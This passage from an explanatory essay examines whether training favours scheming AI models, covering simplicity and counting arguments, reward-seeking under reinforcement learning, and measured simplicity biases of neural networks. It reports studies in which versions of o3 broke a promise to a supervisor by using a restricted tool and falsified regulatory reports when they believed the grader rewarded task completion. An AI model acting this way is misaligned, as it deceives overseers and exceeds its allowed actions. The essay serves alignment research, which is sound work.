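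Rewriting a network also requires choosing a programming language. Carlsmith finds it unclear when this choice matters, though discussions often dismiss it because it changes lengths by at most a constant. *Parameter simplicity* instead counts the parameters that the network uses for an algorithm, so it requires no second language. It also gives a reason to expect training to favour simplicity, since an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free to raise the reward in other ways. Carlsmith also warns against using "simpler" to mean only "more probable beforehand", because schemers would then be simple by definition if they were likely, and their simplicity could not be a reason to expect them.

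Even if training were proven to favour simple solutions, it might not favour simple goals. Training may favour simple solutions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so simple guesses about them tend to be right. Carlsmith points out that this explanation does not apply to goals, because there is no true goal for a guess to match.

### How many bits a simpler goal could save

Carlsmith first estimates how much room a concept such as honesty takes up. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them for such concepts and knows at least 10,000, each concept takes up at most about a million parameters on average. Leaving out the concept of honesty would therefore save a schemer only about a millionth of its parameters, and a schemer needs the concept anyway, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to pretend. The relevant quantity is the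 extra room needed to turn a concept the model already has into its goal.

Suppose the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, and its goal is a number that points to one of them. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the intended goal is at position 12,634, reward is at position 35,364, and some goal that leads to scheming is among the first 100. In binary, these numbers take 14 bits, 16 bits and at most 7 bits, so the scheming goal's number is at least 7 bits shorter than the other two. This difference depends on the order of the list, much as the lengths of Mirror and Flip depended on the toy language. If the list began with the concepts that mattered most in training, the intended goal and reward might have the shortest numbers.

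For a larger estimate, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion. Identifying a concept by number then takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a schemer needs about 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals but that the difference may be very small.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training favours simplicity. If shorter algorithms help only by freeing parameters, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion will hardly affect the reward. But if training picked each model with probability 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, saving 50 bits would make the schemer 2⁵⁰ times as likely as the other candidate. The size of the rest of the model wouldn't change these odds, because both candidates contain it. Carlsmith does not assume that training works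 this way, and the saving being tiny relative to the whole model is reassuring only if training doesn't.

Even under such a prior, the conclusion would be uncertain. A 60-bit routine for deciding when to pretend would outweigh the 50-bit saving, and that saving is smaller than the hundreds of bits by which Kolmogorov expected description lengths to differ between reasonable machines.

A strong preference for simple goals also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce a schemer that wants hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this and notes that most stories about schemers involve goals with some connection to training. The connection might exist because training makes the concepts it uses simpler to pursue, but this would make reward and the intended goal simpler too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses simplicity to support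 a forecast of reward-seeking instead. It calls this a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and a model that wants it needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A schemer needs at least one more step of reasoning, from its own goal to the usefulness of reward.

### Counting goals

The counting argument compares how many goals could produce each kind of model, not their description length. Almost any long-term goal can lead a model to scheme, whereas a model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. So there are "more" schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to select one. Hubinger illustrated this with Christian figures. A model like Christ, who wants exactly what God wants, can have only one goal. A model like Martin Luther, who follows the Bible, can point to the Bible in several ways. A model like Blaise Pascal, who behaves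 well for the sake of a later benefit, can have any number of goals.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should give that possibility substantial weight unless we can explain why training avoids them all. In general, according to *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), a counting argument holds that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

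In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the reasoning behind counting arguments for deceptive models also predicts that neural networks never generalise. There are more ways to memorise the training data than to generalise, because a network that only memorises can give any answers to new questions. Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums. Training on 992 problems fixes only 992 of the answers. A function picked at random from those that remain gets about one new problem in 20,000 right. Counting every function equally therefore predicts almost complete failure on new problems, but real networks trained on this task do generalise.

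Networks that memorise their training data and fail on new data do exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. These networks scored almost perfectly in training and no better than chance on new data. In one experiment, ordinary training passed close to many such networks, all with less than 53 percent accuracy on new data, and ended at one with 98.5 percent. The good result must therefore come from the inductive bias of training, which a uniform count leaves out.

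Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its predictions depend on how we divide up the outcomes. It gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6 if we count faces, but predicts that the die should often come to rest on a corner if we count every orientation in space. They also doubt that goals are suitable things to count. In their view, which resembles Dennett's, a goal is a way of summarising behaviour, so a network has no separate goal that training could select from a set of possible goals. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

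They offer a similar parody of the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could give the same answer to every new question, which is a very simple rule, so a preference for simplicity would favour overfitting. Carlsmith replied that a function does not seem simple if it fits the training data and then switches to something quite different. A schemer's behaviour also switches, but its program may not need a separate rule for the switch, because a single goal gives it reason to behave well in training and badly later.

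Carlsmith used an analogy to answer the parody of the counting argument. Bob went out to eat in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican restaurants and one Indian restaurant. If we know nothing else, we should think he quite likely ate Chinese food. We then learn that he spent another evening playing golf, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. We would have guessed wrong about that evening by counting, but that tells us little about which food he likes.

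Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting does not show that it avoids schemers. To show that, we would have to know which bias in training prevents overfitting, and whether that bias also favors honest models over schemers. Carlsmith notes that the obvious candidate is a bias toward simplicity, which leads back to the simplicity argument.

### Functions, algorithms and weight settings

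Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but argued that counting algorithms is valid. Only one function continues a straight line, but a huge number of programs compute it. In a commenter's example, with the figures slightly changed here, a model is a file of 8 million bits. A table of the training data takes up 4 million bits and leaves the other 4 million free to have any value. A simple rule takes up only 1,000 bits and leaves 7,999,000 free. Far more files therefore contain the simple rule, so if we count files, we should expect the model to generalise.

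In general, a program of L bits appears in a share 2⁻ᴸ of the files, so counting files amounts to using a simplicity prior. Another commenter applied this to goals. A program that uses whatever random bits happen to be in its goal slot as its goal is shorter than one that specifies "helpfulness" there. If the intended goal takes g bits to specify and scheming takes s additional bits of code, the odds are

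schemers : honest model = 2^(g − s) : 1.

The counting argument and Hubinger's simplicity argument then give the same answer. Both favour schemers if g is larger than s.

The choice of what to count can completely change how candidate models rank. Suppose three kinds of model fit the training data, and each then faces 30 yes-or-no questions that never came up in training. An honest model has the intended goal and gives the intended answers. A schemer has one of 1,024 goals, each of which leads to different answers. A memoriser stores the training data and answers the new questions arbitrarily, in any of about a billion ways.

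The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a program for pursuing goals takes 100 bits, plus 10 to specify the intended goal or 4 to specify scheming, while a table of the training data takes 500. The numbers may be quite different inside a network. Suppose pursuing goals there fixes 300 bits' worth of weights. The intended goal fixes only 5 more because training has already built up its concept, while scheming fixes 20 more. A table fixes 800 in total.

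| Kind of model | Functions | Weight by program length | Share of weight settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 2⁻³⁰⁵ |
| Schemers | 1,024 | 2⁻¹⁰⁴ | 2⁻³²⁰ |
| Memorisers | about 1 billion | 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ |

A uniform prior over functions makes memorisers the most likely, followed by schemers and then the honest model. A prior based on program length makes schemers the most likely, at 64 to 1 over the honest model, and memorisers the least likely. Schemers lead under this prior only because there are 1,024 of them; each has a program of 114 bits, compared with 110 for the honest model. A prior based on the share of weight settings favours the honest model over schemers by about 33,000 to 1.

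Belrose rejected the assumption that there is a determinate fact about which algorithm a network is running. Without such a fact, one cannot sort networks by algorithm and count them. Belrose also saw no reason why conclusions about the universal prior should apply to gradient descent, and asked for an argument based on a mathematical description of very wide networks with random weights. Hubinger agreed that the universal prior is a poor model of neural networks in many ways and had used it mainly to expose an error. Hubinger also liked the idea of an argument based on random networks, but warned that their low-level properties are hard to connect to deception.

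Belrose's objection makes the column for program length hard to apply to a real network, because someone has to decide which program the network is running. In principle, we can find the share of weight settings without making that decision. A schemer that would ever act on its goal gives different outputs from an honest model on some inputs, so we can sort weight settings by their behaviour on all inputs. In practice, nobody can test all inputs or estimate the shares for a large model.

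The AI researcher Alex Turner similarly argues that a sound counting argument would have to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, taking into account that many weight settings compute the same function. Hubinger agrees that researchers do not understand this space well enough, and Turner concludes that counting arguments provide essentially no evidence for scheming. If he is right, the probability of scheming would depend on other considerations and need not be near zero.

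Turner and Hubinger also disagree less in practice than the debate suggests. Turner's claim covers models that learn to predict text and then receive light training on human feedback, but not systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents. Hubinger likewise considers deception unlikely in models that have only learned to predict text, and worries mainly about later training.

### What reinforcement learning selects

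Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high score from a *grader*, usually an automated one. Turner objects to the common inference that models trained this way will want high scores, because in the usual algorithms the reward only controls how strongly each output changes the weights. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether some models are nevertheless *reward-seeking*, meaning that they act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards.

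Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The preferences have to conflict because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. As a check, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

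They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task.

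| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference in belief roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplies them by about 68 in the late one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar effect in a test that pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports.

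The result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference could come from the models, their training or details of the method.

To see what the o3 result implies about priors, it helps to separate where a strategy starts from how fast it spreads. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that a pattern of thought will spread to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes its own selection. In a simplified version, each round of training multiplies the probability of strategy A by a factor w_A, which is larger if A earns more reward, and likewise for B. After n rounds,

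odds of A to B = starting odds × (w_A / w_B)ⁿ.

If A's factor is 1 percent larger, 1,000 rounds multiply its odds by about 21,000, enough to overcome starting odds of 10,000 to 1 against it. If both strategies earn the same reward, the odds never change. Reward plays the same role as data in Bayes' rule, where descriptions that make the same predictions keep their prior odds.

When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker earns as much as a model that does what its developers intend, and it earns more when the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. The trend in the o3 run could therefore come from selection by reward, so it doesn't directly support the claim that reward-seeking has a short description. Højmark and colleagues also mention that models may find reward-seeking more easily as they learn more about their own situation.

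A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with relative success. Suppose half of a model's outputs have some trait, and training multiplies the probability of those outputs by 1.1 and of the rest by 0.9. The trait's share then rises from 50 to 55 percent, whether or not the trait caused the higher reward.

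In a simulation that rewarded actions only for their quality, a separate trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones. If no available action displayed the trait, it could neither spread nor decline, so selection in this simulation would not affect a plan to misbehave after training. The effect in a network is less clear because its behaviours share weights, so reinforcing a visible behaviour could also strengthen a hidden disposition.

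Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One possible pressure is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A rough calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose training spreads T attempts evenly over N environments. A specialised trick works in only one of them, where the model initially tries it in a share s of its attempts. Reward-seeking works everywhere, and the model initially tries it in a share q of all attempts. Training then reinforces the trick about sT/N times and reward-seeking about qT times, so reward-seeking gets more reinforcement if

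N > s/q.

With s at 1 percent and q at 1 in 100,000, this takes more than 1,000 environments. If q were ten times smaller, it would take ten times as many. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, greater variety can similarly make up for a lower prior probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

This calculation still uses a prior, given by the shares s and q, which describe the model before reinforcement learning. Unlike a simplicity prior, it doesn't require choosing a reference machine, because researchers can estimate the shares by sampling the model's outputs. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how this starting point affects the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which strategies that are already common gain most. The calculation also assumes that reinforcing reward-seeking in one environment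 strengthens it in all the others. Whether it does depends on the network's inductive bias, because the network could instead learn a separate habit for each environment.

Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Only the second kind is a schemer. Both kinds follow the grader while oversight lasts and earn the same reward, except for whatever the schemer loses by spending effort on its plans. Selection by reward can therefore make both kinds more common without changing the proportion of schemers among them.

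## What simplicity biases neural networks have been measured to have

Forecasts of learned search and of scheming depend on which solutions training tends to produce, and forecasters have mostly had to guess at this tendency. Researchers can measure part of it by setting a network's weights at random, recording which function the network computes, and repeating this many times. The functions that come up often are the ones the network is biased towards before it has been trained on any data.

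### Random weights and the functions they compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied this method to a network small enough for the same function to turn up more than once. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The units used ReLU, an *activation function* that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 binary digits, one for each combination's output, describes a function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸.

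In the experiment, 10 billion random weight settings produced some functions again and again. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The r-th most frequent function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), which is about 1.1 percent for the most frequent one. Extended to all functions, this curve spans 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of 10 billion can directly show only about the first ten. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference.

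The frequent functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues gave each function a complexity score K̃(f) and found that the frequencies respected the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. There is a general reason to expect this. Anyone who knows how a network maps weights to functions can in principle calculate every function's probability and give the likeliest functions the shortest names. A function with a probability of 1 in 1,000 then needs a name of about 10 bits. A frequent function therefore always has a short description, provided that the map from weights to functions has one too.

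*Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* points out that maps of this kind also have many simple outputs with a very low probability. The universal prior, by contrast, gives every short program a high probability. So even if a planner were proved to have a short description, random network weights might still hardly ever produce one.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a perceptron, a network with a single unit, has a bias of this kind. With random weights, a perceptron is more likely to compute functions that give the same answer to most inputs, and this alone makes complex functions improbable. Valle Pérez and colleagues again found that the more probable labellings were simpler in a larger network that labels photographs, using a different complexity score.

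### What the score counts as simple

The small network's score comes from Lempel-Ziv compression, which detects repetition. A basic version goes through a string from left to right, repeatedly cutting off the shortest piece that differs from every earlier piece, and counts the pieces. Sixteen zeros give five pieces (0, 00, 000, 0000 and 00000, with one zero left over). The string 0100011011000001 gives eight: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and 001.

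The second string follows a simple rule, which is to write down all binary words in order of length. A short program can continue it forever, so its Kolmogorov complexity stays low while the number of pieces keeps growing. Lempel-Ziv compression treats the string as irregular because it only detects patterns that it can reproduce by copying, not those that take a calculation to find.

This limits what the experiments can show about optimizers. A planner may be a short program that runs for a long time, and its list of choices may compress poorly under a method that only copies earlier strings. A bias towards low Lempel-Ziv scores would then disfavour the planner's behaviour, even if a bias towards short programs favoured it.

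Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar correlations with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for a function and how often its output changes when an input changes. These measures detected different regularities, and none of them is Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity would not give a definite order for functions this small, because each function is only 128 bits long and the complexities assigned by reasonable reference machines can differ by hundreds of bits.

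### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simplicity and frequency does not show that simplicity is why networks perform well on new data. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether performance changes too. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) weakens the bias by using tanh as the activation function and increasing the size of the random weights, which pushes the network into a chaotic regime. This would not work with ReLU, where the bias hardly depends on the size of the weights.

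The experiment used the same seven inputs, with ten layers of 40 units, and drew 100 million weight settings for each weight scale. At a scale of 1, simple and complex functions had about the same total probability, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K while the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K). A uniform count of functions ignores this fall in probability, so it wrongly predicts that networks never generalise.

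The cancellation needs a strong bias. If a function's probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at complexity K would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions of 100 bits would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions of 50 bits. Something similar happened at a weight scale of 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random weights nearly always produced a complex one.

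Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. For simple targets, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. They usually found a function simpler than the target, while those with the weaker bias usually found a more complex one. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

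The measured prior also predicted the outcome of training fairly well. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, this probability is about 4 percent for a function that is wrong on 5 percent of inputs, and about 1 in 100 million for one that is wrong on a quarter of them. Multiplying the prior by this probability gave roughly the same distribution of complexities as training did. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse as the weight scale and the number of layers increased.

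This is good evidence that the bias helps small networks generalise, but weaker evidence about large language models. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in such models probably comes from further biases introduced by the training algorithm.

### Different architectures prefer different levels of complexity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that a bias towards simplicity is not a general property of neural networks. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of points and measured how irregular the outputs were in three ways. One was Lempel-Ziv compression. The other two broke the function into waves or polynomials and measured how much of it came from high frequencies or high orders.

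| Towards simpler functions | Little effect | Towards more complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Number of units per layer | Tanh, Gaussian and sine activation functions |
| Small weights | Size of the constants added in each layer | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer | | More layers |
| Residual connections, which let signals skip a layer | | Multiplying internal signals together |

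These effects interact. For example, extra layers and larger weights make little difference to a plain ReLU network. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. It could be trained but was practically useless.

Changing the level of complexity a network is biased toward can also change which of two solutions it learns. In one experiment, both the shape of a handwritten digit and the colour of a band next to it predicted the right answer. Networks biased toward very simple functions relied on the colour. Those biased toward intermediate complexity relied more on the digit, and those biased toward still higher complexity were worse at recognising it. Both solutions fit the training data, so the architecture determined which one the network learned. Architecture might similarly determine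 whether a network learns a planner or a set of rules.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a similar starting bias. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2, each with new random weights. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and replacing the activation function changed how repetitive they were. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that untrained transformers are extremely biased toward particular next tokens. It traces this to the layers, which make the internal representations of different texts more and more alike.

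In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later searched for the best bias for each task. They used an outer training process to adjust the activation function while an inner one repeatedly trained networks from scratch. For image classification, the learned functions were very close to the ones in common use. When the network had to output the class as a number instead, irregular activation functions that led to more complex solutions worked better. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activation functions closed the performance gap between simple networks and decision trees.

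Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did the same for transformers in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*. On small algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, adjusted transformers learned up to three times as fast as standard ones. But an adjustment for one task rarely helped with another, and many made other tasks harder. On ordinary text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over better. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit natural language better than code and are poorly suited to algorithmic skills. If search is more like adding numbers than like continuing a sentence, the bias of standard transformers may work against it, but the experiments did not include a planning task.

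### Whether training only finds what is common

Using the prior of random weights to predict training assumes that training finds solutions roughly in proportion to how common they are. The related *volume hypothesis* holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than the others, so training is more likely to land on them.

Earlier tests of the volume hypothesis disagreed. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fit a training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and estimated the volumes with a method from molecular physics. Their results mostly supported the hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement.

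They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Almost no random setting fits hundreds of examples, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which counts rare states without waiting for them to come up by chance:

1. Start a random walk that flips a few weights at a time, and record the network's accuracy on the training and test data.
2. Each time the walk visits a combination of accuracies, make that combination less attractive for future steps.
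3. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, read off how strongly each one had to be discouraged. Common combinations needed the most discouragement.

The table shows the test accuracy of the basic network with typical random weights that fit all the training data and with weights found by gradient descent.

| Training examples | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
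|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Both tasks have ten classes, so guessing would score 10 percent. So random weights that fit the data do generalise, but gradient descent generalises better. Its advantage on digits shrinks from 30 points to 13.5 as the training set grows. This trend doesn't always hold. In a deeper network, for example, the advantage on digits grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples.

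The two earlier results are therefore compatible, but a gap remains at 600 examples, and this experiment doesn't show whether it would close in a large network with ordinary weights. Estimates of how likely training is to produce a schemer or a planner should allow for this gap, because they concern behaviour that the training data don't determine, and the prior of random weights was least reliable when the data determined the least.

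### Volume is not description length

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a more exact account of volume for a Bayesian learner. Near weights that predict perfectly, the volume of settings whose error is below a small number e scales roughly as e^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. With n data points, the learner in effect penalises a solution by about λ ln n nats, so it favours the solution with the smaller λ when two fit equally well.

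Suppose the error is w², where w is a single weight. The weights with an error below e then cover a range proportional to e^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the range is proportional to e^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. With a million data points, the penalty is 6.9 nats in the first case and 3.5 nats in the second. Both solutions use one weight, so they would be equally complex if complexity were measured by counting weights.

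Two programs of the same length can differ in the same way. On a Turing machine that sometimes misreads a symbol of its own program, a symbol that matters usually adds 1/2 to λ, but it adds at most 1/3 if the program still gives the right answer after the machine misreads that symbol once. A Bayesian learner can therefore prefer a program that corrects its own errors to one of the same length that does not. A program can correct errors by repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote, which takes longer, so the learner can prefer a slower program where a speed prior would favor a faster one.

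The learning coefficient also depends on the data, unlike the length of a program. It is still unclear how closely ordinary training follows the Bayesian learner in the theory, and whether training has any bias toward error correction. But the theory shows that a bias toward solutions that take up a large volume is different from a bias toward short programs, so evidence for the first is not automatically evidence for the second.

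### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, return to description length but count the data as well as the model. On their account, a network behaves as if it chose the model p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the model in bits, N is the number of examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. More data can therefore pay for a longer model.

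The test used images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as small or large. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, its shape was a better one, and arbitrary watermarks were the most informative but took many bits to memorise. The following lengths are invented for illustration.

| Clue | Length of model | Extra bits per example | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 bits | 0.4 | Below 2,000 examples |
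| Shape | 450 bits | 0.2 | From 2,000 to 10,000 examples |
| Watermark | 1,450 bits | 0.1 | Above 10,000 examples |

Marty and colleagues report that trained networks switched from one clue to another in the order the theory predicts. More data first made the networks more robust and then less so, because they came to rely on watermarks, which stop helping when conditions change.

The same formula applies to a planner that competes with rules of thumb. If the planner predicts the training data better, enough data will outweigh its greater length in any language, but the language affects how much is needed. If the planner saves 0.1 bits per example, a language that makes it 10,000 bits longer means it needs 100,000 more examples to overtake the rules. If the planner and the rules predict equally well, more data makes no difference and only L(p) matters. Marty and colleagues measure L(p) relative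 to the learner itself, since a learning method may have knowledge of the task built in. This avoids an arbitrary reference machine, but a length measured for one network may not hold for another.

### Small weights and short programs

Developers usually train networks with *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one kind of network, small weights correspond to short programs. The theorem covers *looped* transformers, which apply the same layers over and over, for as many steps as they need, with a memory that grows at each step. All weights are multiples of a fixed number δ and stay below a fixed maximum. For a function f that gives an output for every input, the smallest possible weight norm satisfies

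min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power p, with p at least 1. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

A weight of the smallest nonzero size adds exactly 1 to the left-hand side, so the norm is at least the number of nonzero weights. To turn a network with n nonzero weights into a program, one lists their positions, at about log₂ n bits each, and adds a fixed number of bits for each unit of norm, which gives about n log₂ n bits in total. Conversely, one can store a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights in a large table and add a small circuit that reads the table and runs the program. Both constructions have the same leading term.

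The approach to that limit is slow. For a program of 2²⁰ (about a million) bits, the formula gives 52,000 nonzero weights, while the table in Musat's proof needs about 387,000. A better construction might need fewer, but the theorem does not show that one exists.

For the same reason, the theorem holds for every reference machine. A compiler constant of 100,000 bits makes no difference in the limit, because K(f) becomes so much larger. But this also means the theorem cannot be used to rank two functions whose complexities differ by a small amount, such as the 50 bits that a schemer might save by having a simpler goal.

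Musat also shows that the result does not extend easily from the smallest norm to a whole prior. If one draws the network weights independently at random, then as networks grow, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost all networks never produce any output. Giving each function a prior weight that falls exponentially with its smallest norm also fails, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K and the prior weights fall too slowly to offset their number, so the total is infinite. The theorem also concerns the best possible network weights and leaves open whether training finds them.

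Whether small weights favour a planner may depend on the architecture. A looped network can run for longer without using more weights, so its weight norm measures program length but not computing time. For networks without loops, Musat cites a result by Jacot that relates the smallest weight norm to the size of a Boolean circuit, and a circuit needs more gates for every extra step. The same training method could therefore penalize a long search heavily in a network without loops but not at all in a looped one. Language models that write out intermediate steps before answering also run in a kind of loop, so they are closer to looped networks than a single pass through a transformer is.

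### Whether this is Solomonoff's prior

Mingard and colleagues liken their networks to Solomonoff's universal prior, because both allow every hypothesis and favour simple ones exponentially. Sterkenburg thinks this comparison adds little, since any computable learning method approximates the universal prior of some machine. One can build that machine so that, within some limit on computing time, it runs only that method.

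The objection is right about the label, but it does not undermine the measurements. Mingard and colleagues took their score from existing work on compression rather than constructing it to fit the networks, so the results could have turned out differently. They did for networks with large weights and tanh activations, which also did worse on simple targets. Sterkenburg recommends asking which kinds of data this bias suits, and Teney and colleagues' experiments with different tasks begin to answer that.

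Sterkenburg's objection has less force when researchers name the machine in advance. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks on data generated by a universal machine of their choice, so it is meaningful to ask how closely the networks approximate that machine's prior. But the bias comes from the training data, and data from another machine would produce a different bias. Such an experiment can show what networks can learn, but not which machine describes the bias of ordinary training on text or games.

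In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend the universal prior by giving up the idea of absolute simplicity. They measure program length relative to an *information vantage point*, which includes everything the learner can already look up. For example, a program that prints *Hamlet* is long if it has to contain the text, but short if it can look up a copy. They prove that another predictor can beat this prior only to the extent that its own code already contains information about the data.

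This gives a principled reason to use different machines for different learners, but it does not identify the right machine for a given network. Identifying it requires knowing which functions the network's architecture and training make easy to reach, which is what the experiments are meant to measure.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares planners with rule-followers. The smallest networks compute a yes-or-no output from seven inputs, and the larger ones mostly label images. Teney and colleagues' algorithmic tasks include copying, adding and finding an item in a list, but none requires choosing an action by its consequences. A bias toward smooth or repetitive functions over noise does not show whether a network would be biased toward a search with a goal over a good set of heuristics, since both are much simpler than noise.

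An experiment could test this directly by training a small network to control a robot in a grid, given the positions of the robot and the exit. Training would use only a few exits, so that a policy that plans a route and a policy that has memorised turns would act the same in training but differently on new exits. Researchers could use the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate what fraction of the weight settings that fit the training data act like the planner on new exits, and compare this with the fraction of trained networks that do. They could then repeat the experiment with other activation functions, with more layers and with loops.

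Even this would compare only behaviour, because the probability P(f) sums over all weight settings that compute the function f, however they compute it. If a network that searches and a network that stores the answers agree on every input, they count as the same function, and we can tell them apart only by their internals.

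## Whether a search algorithm can be read off a network's internals

Anyone who defines optimizers by an internal search will want to look for that search directly. A trained network's internal variables are its *activations*, the large arrays of numbers that it calculates from its input. None of them is labelled "candidate plan", so to say that the network carries out a search, one needs a rule for translating its activations into the variables of a search algorithm.

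### What it means to implement an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of translating a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm. It treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from others. A network implements the algorithm if some map from activations to variables still holds when an experimenter changes some of the activations and lets the network continue running. The translated result must match what the algorithm produces after the corresponding change to its variables.

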